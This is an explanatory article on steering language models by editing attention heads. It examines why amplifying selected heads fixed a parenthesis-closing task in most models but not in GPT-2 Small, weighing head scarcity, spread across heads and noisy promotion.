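# Why steering through attention heads works in some language models but not others

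## How attention heads affect a model's output, and how they are edited

Steering a language model means changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it turns a prompt into an answer, without changing its weights. Some steering methods edit attention heads, which are small units that copy information from one position in a text to another. The models discussed here have between about a hundred and about a thousand of them. These edits take little compute because the model doesn't have to be retrained, and they leave most of the network unchanged. They also fail in ways that nobody has fully explained. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports results for RASTEER, a method that multiplies the outputs of a model's most reliable heads. RASTEER raised some models' accuracy on a simple task from 0% to about 100%, but it gained little on the same task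 with GPT-2 Small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. To judge the possible explanations, readers need to know what a head contributes to a prediction and how an edit changes that contribution.

### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer of the GPT-2 type produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes each new token from all the tokens before it. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Rome is in". The correct next token is "Italy", but a model may wrongly rank "France" higher.

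The model looks up each token of the prompt in an embedding table to get a vector, then adds information about the token's position. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers. Each position keeps its own vector, and the components of the network change it only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added.

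GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads that run side by side, followed by a feed-forward network. If $x_i$ is the vector that a head receives at position $i$, the head's output there is

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The four matrices belong to that head alone, and training sets their values. The head uses $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to compare the current position with itself and each earlier one, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. These weights determine where the head attends, meaning which positions it copies from. The other two matrices determine what it copies. $W_V$ compresses the vector at each position to $d_h$ numbers, often 64 or 128, and $W_O$ expands the weighted sum of these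 compressed vectors back to full width. At the last token of "Rome is in", a head might put most of its weight on "Rome" and copy information about its country.

Transformer code usually stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding each head's result to the residual stream independently. It therefore makes sense to edit one head without editing the others in its layer.

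The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It computes $\mathrm{FF}(x)=g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, and it too adds the result to the stream. Before each of these parts, and once more after the last layer, the model normalises the vector:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+b.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, and $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned. (Llama models use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean.) Finally, the model multiplies the normalised vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. Under greedy decoding, the model predicts the token with the highest logit, so an edit that corrects its completion of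 "Rome is in" has to raise the logit of "Italy" above that of "France".

### What one head adds to each token's score

Because the components only ever add, the final vector at the last position $n$ is a sum of the embedding, the head outputs and the feed-forward outputs. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up afterwards. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, accordingly write the logits, with normalisation left out, as

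$$\text{logits}=x_n^{0}W_U+\sum_{l,k}h_n^{l,k}W_U+\sum_{l}\mathrm{FF}_n^{l}W_U,$$

where $l$ counts layers and $k$ counts the heads within a layer.

The term $h_n^{l,k}W_U$ is a list of scores, one per token, that gives a single head's direct contribution to the prediction. Multiplying an internal vector by $W_U$ is known as the logit lens. Researchers first used it in 2020 to inspect the whole residual stream after each layer, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) treats applying it to single components as an extension of the same idea. A head's output is itself a sum over source positions, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to calculate how much each part of a prompt adds to a token's logit through each head. Rai and colleagues rank heads by their lens scores.

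The lens measures only a head's direct effect on the output. A head's output also changes what all later layers receive, and the lens does not capture the effects of that change. For example, *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates that later layers can erase what a head added.

The last normalisation causes a separate problem because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so removing one head also rescales what every other component contributed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each head, they computed the lens score of the correct next token using the original $\sigma$. They then subtracted the head's output from the final vector, normalised again, and compared the actual change in the token's logit with the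 lens score. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the actual change (confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a copy of the model fine-tuned to run without normalisation, the difference was zero. Lens scores are therefore a rough guide to how much a head matters in GPT-2 Small, the model whose failure needs explaining. They should be a better guide to which tokens the head favours, since a fixed $\sigma$ divides the scores of all tokens alike.

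### Four kinds of edit

The main ways of editing heads all appeared in papers from 2023, and later methods mostly refine them.

The simplest is to multiply a head's output by a scaling factor α:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;\alpha h.$$

Multiplying a head's output by α amplifies its contribution when α is above 1, removes it when α is 0, and reverses it when α is negative. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), multiplying one "memory head" by −0.7 made a model switch to the city named in the prompt in 86% of the cases where it had answered from memory. Because each token's logit is a sum of contributions, such an edit directly changes the logit by (α − 1) times the head's contribution to it. Suppose "France" leads "Italy" by 10.5 to 10, and one head contributes 2 to "France" and 3 to "Italy". Doubling the head's output raises the logits to 12.5 and 13, so the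 answer changes to "Italy" even though the logit of the wrong token, "France", also rises.

Multiplying a head's output cannot make the head add anything new. To test how much this matters, Stoehr and colleagues used an optimiser to find either multipliers or free vectors to add, across all layers and token positions of GPT-2 Small. On two simple tasks, the multipliers flipped the answer about as well as the added vectors. The multipliers scaled the joint output of a layer's heads and the feed-forward outputs, so the result does not carry over directly to single heads, but it is evidence against the idea that multiplication is inherently ineffective in GPT-2 Small. RASTEER uses values of α between 1.1 and 2.0. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses values from 0 to 3, and scales only the part of a head's output that comes through chosen links between tokens.

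A second option is to add a direction. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edit the small vector $z$ that a head has computed before $W_O$ expands it:

$$z\;\rightarrow\;z+c\,s\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the direction, $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $c$ is the strength. They ran LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, on true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For every head they trained a small classifier to tell the true answers from the false ones by that head's activations alone; the best classifier was right 83.3% of the time. They kept the 48 heads with the best classifiers and let $\theta$ point from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. With $c$ = 15, the share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. *REAL* (2025) follows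 the same recipe with a different way of choosing heads, and by now the original serves as a baseline for newer methods, for instance in Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*.

One can also take the vector from the model's own behaviour on other prompts. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, collected a set $P_t$ of prompts with worked examples of a task $t$, such as words followed by their opposites, and averaged each head's output at the last token:

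$$\bar h^{\,t}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}h(p).$$

Next they shuffled the example answers in the prompts, replaced one head's output at a time with its average for the task, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J (six billion parameters), they kept the ten heads with the largest average rise across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' averages, $v_t=\sum\bar h^{\,t}$. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the residual stream at one layer can make the model answer a word given on its own with its opposite. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) still scores heads this way, over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each.

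Multiplying, adding and inserting all change what a head puts into the stream. PASTA, the method of Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, changes the attention weights instead. The user marks a part $G$ of the prompt, and the chosen heads then use

$$a_{ij}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{cases}a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j\in G\\ \lambda\,a_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

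with $C_i$ chosen so that the weights again sum to one. At $\lambda$ = 0.01, the value in the experiments, a head with 10% of its weight on the marked part ends up with about 92% there. When Zhang and colleagues marked an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the share of valid JSON from LLaMA-7B rose from 60.0% to 96.6%.

They also found that steering every head works worse than steering a selection. Li and colleagues found the same. On a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness, their baseline was 30.5%, editing all heads gave 35.4%, and editing selected heads gave 42.3%. A successor to PASTA, *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), steers only about a quarter of the heads in each steered layer for a similar reason.

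### When an edit counts as working

An edit works if it improves the model on held-out prompts (those not used to choose the heads or tune the edit's strength) without doing damage elsewhere. Stoehr and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the edit should also flip the answer, leave the probabilities of unrelated tokens nearly unchanged, and change only a few parts of the model.

An edit can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. In GPT-J, PASTA raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share of outputs with the right answer in the JSON fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. In LLaMA-7B, both shares rose. Li and colleagues checked for damage by measuring how well the edited model predicted ordinary web text, and found that it did somewhat worse (a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.16 before the edit). They also saw a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness,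 because a model can score perfectly on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to everything. However, the same edit, without retuning, raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

Rai and colleagues used one set of prompts to rank heads, another to pick α and a third for the final test. All three sets came from the same templates, so the held-out test is not very demanding. They checked for damage with HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, but only on the models with about seven billion parameters. The GPT-2 models solve none of its problems even without steering, so HumanEval cannot show whether steering damages them.

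### The models and their head counts

The models in that study come up throughout the debate. The GPT-2 family ranges from 124 million parameters (Small) to 1.5 billion (XL). Meta developed CodeLlama-7b and Llama2-7b, and the research group EleutherAI developed Pythia-6.9b.

| Model | Attention heads | Ten heads as a share of all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 6.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 2.6% |
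| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 1.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 0.8% |
| CodeLlama-7b, Llama2-7b, Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 each | 1.0% |

GPT-2 XL has more heads than models more than four times its size, but its heads are narrower. Each layer of GPT-2 XL divides 1,600 numbers among 25 heads, giving each head 64, while each layer of Llama2-7b divides 4,096 numbers among 32 heads, giving each head 128.

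## Whether the number of heads explains the failure

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the fewest of the seven models that Rai and colleagues steered on a task about closing parentheses in code, so the number of heads may help explain its failure. There are two opposite possibilities. Too few of the model's heads may promote the right answer, which would leave RASTEER with little to amplify. In that case, editing more heads shouldn't help, because the extra heads promote wrong answers. Alternatively, so many heads may each contribute a little to the right answer that editing only some of them misses most of the effect. Accuracy should then rise as RASTEER edits more heads.

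The models had to complete lines of Python such as `print(str(str(str(482` with the token that closes every open parenthesis. Each model has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so there are four sub-tasks, each with one correct token and three distractors. The failure occurs in the sub-task where the answer is four parentheses. Without steering, all four GPT-2 models score 0% on it. With 60 heads amplified, Medium, Large and XL reach about 100%, but Small does not.

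### How many heads favour the right answer

To count the useful heads, Rai and colleagues apply the logit lens to a head's output $h$ at the last token of a prompt $p$ and compare the scores of the four parenthesis tokens. The head gets the prompt right if

$$(hW_U)[t_p]\;\ge\;\max_{u\in D_p}\,(hW_U)[u],$$

where $t_p$ is the correct token and $D_p$ is the set of three distractors. A head's accuracy on a sub-task is the share of the 350 training prompts that it gets right. If it gets at least 70% of them right (245 prompts), it counts as accurate on that sub-task.

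This test depends only on the order of the scores. A head passes whether it adds 0.01 more to the correct token than to any distractor or 5 more. Also, every prompt within a sub-task has the same correct token. A head that favoured four parentheses on every prompt would score 100% on the four-parenthesis sub-task and 0% on the other three. The test therefore can't distinguish a head that tracks how many parentheses are open from one that always favours the same token.

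Some heads do track the parentheses. Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b is almost 100% accurate on all four sub-tasks, better than the full model's average of 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name in the line. GPT-2 XL has a head that is accurate on one, two and three parentheses and attends mainly to a parenthesis that is still open. But such heads are rare. Of the 169 heads across the seven models that are accurate on at least one sub-task, 145 are accurate on only one.

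Most heads are not accurate on any sub-task. Rai and colleagues left heads with an accuracy below 1% out of their plots of the accuracy distributions because there were so many that they would have obscured the rest. This is roughly what one would expect if a head's ranking of the four tokens hardly changes with the number in the prompt, which is the only thing that varies within a sub-task. Rai and colleagues also report that most models have the most high-accuracy components for one parenthesis and progressively fewer for two, three and four, and that this pattern closely follows the full models' performance.

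The pattern is weaker in their list of individual heads. The list gives these counts for the two harder sub-tasks:

| Model | Heads accurate on three | Heads accurate on four | Unsteered accuracy on three | Unsteered accuracy on four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 1 | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4 | 1 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 2 | 7 | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 6 | 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 2 | 4 | 100% | 1% |
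| CodeLlama-7b | 4 | 6 | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 4 | 2 | 100% | 83% |

Four of the seven models have more accurate heads for four parentheses than for three, although none of them does better on four. GPT-2 XL has the most accurate heads on both sub-tasks and gets every prompt wrong on both. Pythia-6.9b has two accurate heads for four parentheses and gets 83% of the prompts right. So the number of accurate heads is a poor predictor of how a model performs before steering, and there was little reason to expect it to be a good predictor of performance after steering.

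GPT-2 Small also has a relatively large share of accurate heads, although their number is small. Its single four-parenthesis head is 0.7% of its heads, a larger share than in Medium (0.3%), Pythia-6.9b (0.2%) or either Llama model. If we count heads that are accurate on any sub-task, Small has 12 out of 144, or 8%, compared with between 2% and 3.5% in the other six models.

### What GPT-2 Medium rules out

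Written out in full, the scarcity argument goes like this:

1. Amplifying heads fixes a sub-task only if the model has at least $n$ heads that are accurate on it, where $n$ is the same for every model.
2. GPT-2 Small has fewer than $n$ heads that are accurate on four parentheses.
3. Therefore steering cannot fix four parentheses in GPT-2 Small.

GPT-2 Medium has one accurate head for four parentheses, and steering raised its accuracy from 0% to about 100%. If the first premise is true, $n$ can therefore be at most one. GPT-2 Small also has one such head, so the second premise is then false and the argument fails. Rai and colleagues conclude for this reason that the low number of accurate heads isn't the sole cause of the failure. They also mention Pythia-6.9b, which has two accurate heads, but it is a much weaker counterexample because it already scored 83% without steering. GPT-2 Medium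 is a closer comparison because it belongs to the same family as GPT-2 Small and also started at 0%.

Scarcity could still help explain the failure if $n$ differs between models. If the components favouring wrong tokens are stronger in GPT-2 Small than in Medium, one accurate head might be enough in Medium but too few in Small, where two or three might have been enough. The low count would then be part of the explanation, together with whatever makes Small harder to correct. The comparison with Medium can't rule this out. It shows only that something besides the count must differ between the two models, since they have the same count but respond differently.

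The two models are also less alike than the matching counts suggest. Medium has twice as many accurate heads for three parentheses, one of which is also accurate on one parenthesis, and its unsteered accuracy on that sub-task is 93%, against 49% for Small. Someone who favours the scarcity explanation could argue that heads that recognise three open parentheses also help with four. The 70% threshold also means that several heads at 65% in Medium would not be counted, though they might well contribute to the result.

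It isn't clear that steering works through the four-parenthesis heads at all. RASTEER ranks heads by how many sub-tasks they are accurate on, and breaks ties by how reliably they promote the right tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the top four heads are therefore the four that are accurate on more than one sub-task, and only one of these is accurate on four parentheses. Rai and colleagues report that the top five heads were enough to bring this model to about 100%, so the edit changed the strength of at most two of its fifteen four-parenthesis heads.

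The same reasoning applies to Pythia-6.9b, where five heads were also enough. The first four heads in its ranking all score below 70% on four parentheses, so the edit included at most one accurate head for that sub-task. The details for GPT-2 Medium are uncertain, because Rai and colleagues say in one place that it needed more than ten heads for a substantial gain and in another that ten raised its accuracy to about 100%. If ten heads were enough, the edit left out two of Medium's twelve accurate heads, and one of those two could be its only head that is accurate on four parentheses.

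This counts against the scarcity explanation either way. If the one or two four-parenthesis heads in the edit produced the effect, a model doesn't need many of them. If other heads produced it, the table above counts the wrong heads. Those heads might fail the test but still help by changing what later layers do. Or they might each favour the right token on, say, 60% of prompts and together shift the sum towards it.

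### When there is nothing to amplify

Scarcity does have one form that no choice of heads could overcome. Let $d_h$ be the amount by which head $h$ raises the correct token above the model's preferred wrong token. If $D$ is the same difference for the whole model, then multiplying the outputs of a set $S$ of heads by α changes it, as far as direct contributions go, to

$$D'=D+(\alpha-1)\sum_{h\in S}d_h.$$

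If $d_h$ is zero or negative for every head, amplifying heads by any α above 1 cannot make $D'$ larger than $D$. Only an edit that adds new information or weakens the harmful heads could then help.

A baseline of 0% shows only that $D$ is negative on every prompt. Suppose that, on every prompt, one head contributes +2 to $D$ and the rest of the model contributes −2.5. Then $D$ is −0.5, and the model is always wrong. Setting α to 1.3 for that head adds 0.6, which raises $D$ to 0.1 and makes the model always right. Because the prompts in a sub-task are nearly identical, a small change like this can flip the answer on all of them at once, so accuracy can jump from 0% to 100% while the logits barely change.

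GPT-2 XL scored 0% on three parentheses until Rai and colleagues amplified five heads, which raised its score to 100%. In a separate experiment with arithmetic problems, it stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction even with 30 heads amplified. The model may have no useful heads to amplify for these tasks, but a poor choice of heads would give the same result.

GPT-2 Small is not in this extreme position on four parentheses, at least as measured by the lens. Head 6 in layer 7 ranks the correct token first on at least 70% of the prompts, so its $d_h$ on those prompts is positive, or zero if there is a tie. The accuracy test doesn't show whether $d_h$ is large enough to matter. A model's heads also don't contain all of its information about a task. In GPT-2 Small, 155 feed-forward neurons are accurate on one sub-task, compared with 235 in Medium, though amplifying neurons did little for any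 of the smaller models.

### Behaviour spread over many heads

Spread starts from the same equation and supposes that the $d_h$ are positive but small. If $N$ heads share a total contribution of $T$ equally, then amplifying $k$ of them raises the difference by

$$(\alpha-1)\,\frac{k}{N}\,T.$$

With α no higher than 2, RASTEER could add at most the fraction $k/N$ of $T$. Editing ten heads would have a large effect in a model where twelve heads matter, but very little in one where five hundred do. Real contributions are not equal, and a good ranking puts the largest first, but an edit still has to cover more heads when a behaviour is spread more evenly across them.

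There is good evidence that models differ in this respect. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors on 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A function vector is a sum of average head outputs that stands in for worked examples. The eleven tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals of countries, and translation between English and four other languages.

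For each model and task, Da Silva and colleagues built vectors from the top 2, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 heads, multiplied them by strengths from 0.5 to 64, and added them at every layer in turn. They varied the strength because the sum of a few heads' outputs can be short compared with the residual stream, and a short vector may have no effect even if it points in the right direction. They tested each setting on 50 word pairs and compared the result with the model's ordinary accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt.

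The number of heads needed varied widely between models. On capitals of countries, GPT-J came close to its best result with a vector built from 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral-7B v0.3 is about the same size, but on the same task its vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half of the model's heads. The number needed also depended on the task. Translation into English, antonyms, past tenses and capitals generally worked best with few heads. Translation out of English did badly with 32 heads or fewer and improved with 64 or 128.

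An edit with a fixed small number of heads would therefore have succeeded in GPT-J and failed in Mistral-7B, even with no difference in what the two models have learned. Spread across more heads would explain this kind of failure, and their overall figures are at least compatible with that explanation. With settings close to those of the original function vector study (2 or 16 heads for most models, at a strength of 1), only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the five-example accuracy. With the full search, 52% did. However, the search varied the strength as well as the number of heads, so the extra heads may not account for the whole gain.

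Even with the full search, no setting reached half of the five-example accuracy in 24% of the combinations. The search went up to 1,024 heads, which is every head in a typical model with seven billion parameters, so editing too few heads can't explain these failures. Da Silva and colleagues also tested task vectors, which replace the entire residual stream at one layer and so involve no choice of heads. Only 35% of combinations reached the 90% mark with these. Much of the difference in how models respond therefore has nothing to do with how many heads are edited.

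Da Silva and colleagues then compared base models with post-trained ones, which have had further training to follow instructions. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models, and the advantage was largest for vectors built from many heads. The researchers suggest that instruction training may spread access to information over more of the network. If so, the same architecture could need a narrow edit before this training and a broad one after it. This explanation is tentative because results varied widely between models, and a model that is steered better with many heads may not need that many. Task vectors, by contrast, tended to work less well after post-training.

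Da Silva and colleagues looked at the number of layers, the number of heads, the width of the residual stream, the vocabulary size and several other features of 36 models, and found no pattern linking them to how a model responds to steering. They couldn't run controlled experiments, because the models also differ in their training data and in how their developers trained them. Still, if the total number of heads had a large and simple effect on steering, some trace of it would probably appear across that many models.

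All of these models are larger than GPT-2 Small, and a function vector inserts an average output, whereas RASTEER amplifies the output a head already has. The study shows that behaviours can be spread across several heads and that the amount of spread varies between models, but we can't infer from it how spread out the parentheses behaviour is in GPT-2 Small.

### Why GPT-2 XL needed more heads in one study

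A more recent study attributes weak results in the largest GPT-2 model to spread across heads. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens when a model has learned two contradictory facts. They trained four existing models further on invented biographies of 2,000 people, half of whom had a second biography that gave, for example, a different university. They also trained a clean copy of each model on only one biography per person. To steer the conflicted model, they ran both copies on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of selected heads in the conflicted model with those from the clean copy. An edit counted as successful if the answer flipped to the one the clean copy had learned.

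With 30 heads replaced, the edit succeeded in 68% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 81% in Llama-3.2-1B, 92% in Qwen3-4B and 98% in OPT-2.7B. To find out why the rates differed, Pham and colleagues varied the number of heads replaced from 1% to 15% of each model's total. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, success rose steeply until about 5% of heads were replaced, then leveled off. In the other two models, it leveled off at about 2% of heads.

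The percentages are similar for GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, but 5% is 60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads and about 26 of Llama-3.2-1B's 512. For Qwen3-4B and OPT-2.7B, 2% is 23 and 20 heads. Using 30 heads was enough to reach the plateau in every model except GPT-2 XL, which needed twice as many. Pham and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 XL needs more heads because it spreads the relevant computation over more of them, not because it is different in kind.

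So a comparison between models can mislead if it uses the same number of heads in each. But the explanation is weaker for amplification, the kind of edit that failed in GPT-2 Small. The same study includes a method, JUICE, that runs the model once to record the heads that contribute most to the desired answer, then runs it again with those heads' outputs multiplied by 5. With 30 heads, JUICE succeeded in 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL, compared with 92% in Llama-3.2-1B and 84% in Qwen3-4B. On a second dataset, of real facts that change over time or that people dispute, GPT-2 XL had the best JUICE result of the four models, at 78%.

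Pham and colleagues then dropped every head that contributed strongly to both of the competing answers. This left about 13 heads per prompt in GPT-2 XL on the invented biographies, and amplifying only those raised success to 98%. Steering a behaviour can evidently take far fewer heads by amplifying their outputs than the 60 it seems to take by replacing them. Replacement has to rebuild the signal for an answer, and many heads may carry parts of that signal, whereas amplification only has to strengthen a few heads that already favour the answer. This fits the result for parentheses, where five heads were enough in the same model.

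JUICE had two advantages over RASTEER. Its multiplier was 5 instead of at most 2, and it chose heads separately for each prompt, using the answer it was meant to produce. The second advantage matters if different prompts rely on different heads, which is another way a behaviour can be spread out. Pham and colleagues found 27 heads in Llama-3.2-1B that ranked among the top contributors on at least half of the prompts, but only 5 in GPT-2 XL. Replacing those 5 flipped the answer less than 5% of the time.

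A method that uses one fixed set of heads would struggle with such a task. But the prompts with invented biographies concern different people, universities and companies, while the four-parenthesis prompts differ only in a three-digit number. There is little reason to expect GPT-2 Small to use different heads for 482 and 691.

### GPT-2 Small against models of the same size

GPT-2 Small may happen to spread its behaviour across more heads than other models of its size. One way to check is to compare it with models that have the same architecture and differ only in training. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for another task, using GPT-2 Small and five models of the same architecture that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. A seed sets the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights.

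The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. He and colleagues paired each prompt with a second one that repeats the other name, so the right answer changes. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from the second prompt, and counted a success if the model now gave the second prompt's answer a higher probability than the original answer. The measure is the smallest number of heads whose replacement succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

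The tests on each model covered every head individually, all 10,296 possible pairs of heads, and all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, using 2,048 prompt pairs. GPT-2 Small needed three heads. Each of the five other models needed two, and in each of them exactly one pair was good enough. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the task, so their behaviour did not reveal this difference.

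GPT-2 Small is slightly more spread than its peers, but this shouldn't be given much weight. The difference is one head, and it depends on the threshold. At 95% instead of 90%, some of the models that differ only in seed need two heads and others need three. One of them went from two to three and back to two during the second half of its training, while its accuracy on the task hardly changed. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 Small separately, with its own data and recipe, so the seed alone can't account for its difference from the other five.

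The small size of all these numbers matters more for the parentheses failure. Three heads are only 2% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, yet editing them controls the model's answer almost completely on at least one task. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models in general have no concentrated behaviours to steer. The number of heads needed also doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. Later in the study, He and colleagues found that recalling a country's capital takes two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in the versions with 0.5 billion and 3 billion.

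The comparison is limited because all six models complete these sentences almost perfectly, while GPT-2 Small gets every four-parenthesis prompt wrong. He and colleagues measured how many heads carry an answer that the model already gives. A model might concentrate a task it does well in a few heads and have only scattered traces of one it does badly. But their result shows that the number of heads a behaviour needs can differ between models with identical architectures, so having 144 heads can't by itself determine how GPT-2 Small responds to steering. Running the parentheses experiment on the other five models would be informative, because they have the same number of heads and might not share the failure.

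### What share of the heads the edit covered

The size of the edits is the strongest evidence against spread. Rai and colleagues amplified up to 60 heads in each model. Sixty heads make up 6% of the total in the models with about seven billion parameters, 5% in GPT-2 XL, 8% in GPT-2 Large, 16% in GPT-2 Medium and 42% in GPT-2 Small.

GPT-2 Small was the only model that didn't reach about 100%, but it should have been the easiest to steer if the failure came from editing too small a part of the network. If every head in a model contributed equally to the right answer, editing 60 heads with α at 2 would add 42% of the total contribution in GPT-2 Small and 5% in GPT-2 XL. For the failure to come from the useful contribution being spread over too many heads, most of that contribution in GPT-2 Small would have to lie in the 84 heads that RASTEER ranked lowest. That would be a failure of the ranking,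 better described as choosing the wrong heads than as choosing too few.

Measuring spread by the number of heads instead of the share wouldn't explain the failure either. GPT-2 XL, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b each needed five heads to reach about 100% on four parentheses, and Llama2-7b needed ten. Larger models generally needed fewer heads, even though they have many more. In the study of contradictory facts, the model with the most heads needed the most replacements. That trend could have made spread a plausible explanation, but the parentheses task shows the opposite trend.

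The more serious worry is that 60 heads are too many to edit in GPT-2 Small. Only 12 of its heads pass the 70% test on any sub-task. The ranking puts those first, so the other 48 heads in the edit fail on all four sub-tasks, yet RASTEER amplifies them by the same factor as the 12 that pass. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found earlier, with other edits, that steering every head works less well than steering a selection. Editing 42% of the heads may cause a similar problem.

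This can't be the whole explanation either, since Rai and colleagues also tried editing fewer heads in GPT-2 Small without success. GPT-2 Medium has 12 accurate heads too, so a 60-head edit there also includes 48 inaccurate ones, yet it worked. However, 48 heads make up a third of the heads in Small and an eighth of those in Medium. Whether they do more harm in Small depends on which tokens they promote and how strongly, which can't be determined from the number of heads.

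## Whether noisy promotion explains the failure

Amplifying heads in GPT-2 Small could fail because of what Rai and colleagues call noisy promotion, in which a component raises the correct token and one or more distractors on the same prompt. The idea is central to their general account of parenthesis errors. In their view, a model that gets these prompts wrong usually has some reliable components, but the unreliable ones outweigh them. If even the best heads in GPT-2 Small were unusually noisy, strengthening them would also strengthen the wrong answers, and accuracy might not change.

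### How a head can be accurate and noisy

The accuracy test depends only on which of the four parenthesis tokens a head scores highest. To measure noise, Rai and colleagues use a second test that judges each token separately. A head with output $h$ promotes token $t$ if

$$(hW_U)[t]\;\ge\;\tau\,\max_{v\in V}\,(hW_U)[v],\qquad \tau=0.5,$$

where $V$ is the whole vocabulary. In other words, a token counts as promoted if its score is at least half of the head's highest score for any token. A head can promote all four parenthesis tokens at once. It can also promote none of them, if its highest score belongs to an unrelated word and is more than twice as large as theirs.

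The researchers then treat each sub-task as a yes-or-no problem. For four parentheses, half of the examples are prompts that need four, and the other half come in equal parts from the other three sub-tasks. Let TP be the number of prompts that need the token and on which the head promotes it, FN the number that need it but on which the head doesn't promote it, and FP the number that need a different token but on which the head promotes this one anyway. Then

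$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

Here are invented scores for a head that is always right and very noisy. We assume it gives every other token in the vocabulary a score of 6 or less.

| Closing parentheses needed | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
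| Three | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Four | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The correct token has the highest score in every row, so the head is 100% accurate on all four sub-tasks. But its highest score is 6, so any token scoring at least 3 counts as promoted, which includes every token in the table. Its recall on each sub-task is therefore 100%, but its precision is only 50%, because it also promotes each token on the half of the examples that need a different one. This gives an F1 of 0.67.

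If the head instead gave 6 to three parentheses and 5 to four in the last row, its accuracy on the four-parenthesis sub-task would fall from 100% to 0%. Its precision, recall and F1 would stay the same, because it would still promote all four tokens on every prompt.

That one change reverses the effect of amplifying the head. On a four-parenthesis prompt, doubling the original head's output adds 6 to the correct token and 5 to its closest rival, so the correct token gains 1 on that rival. Doubling the altered head's output makes the correct token lose 1 relative to a rival. Whatever a head adds to both tokens cancels out, since the prediction depends only on which total is highest. Noisy promotion alone therefore can't make amplification fail. For that to happen, the amplified heads together must also raise some rival at least as much as the correct token, or raise the correct token by too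 small a margin to overtake that rival.

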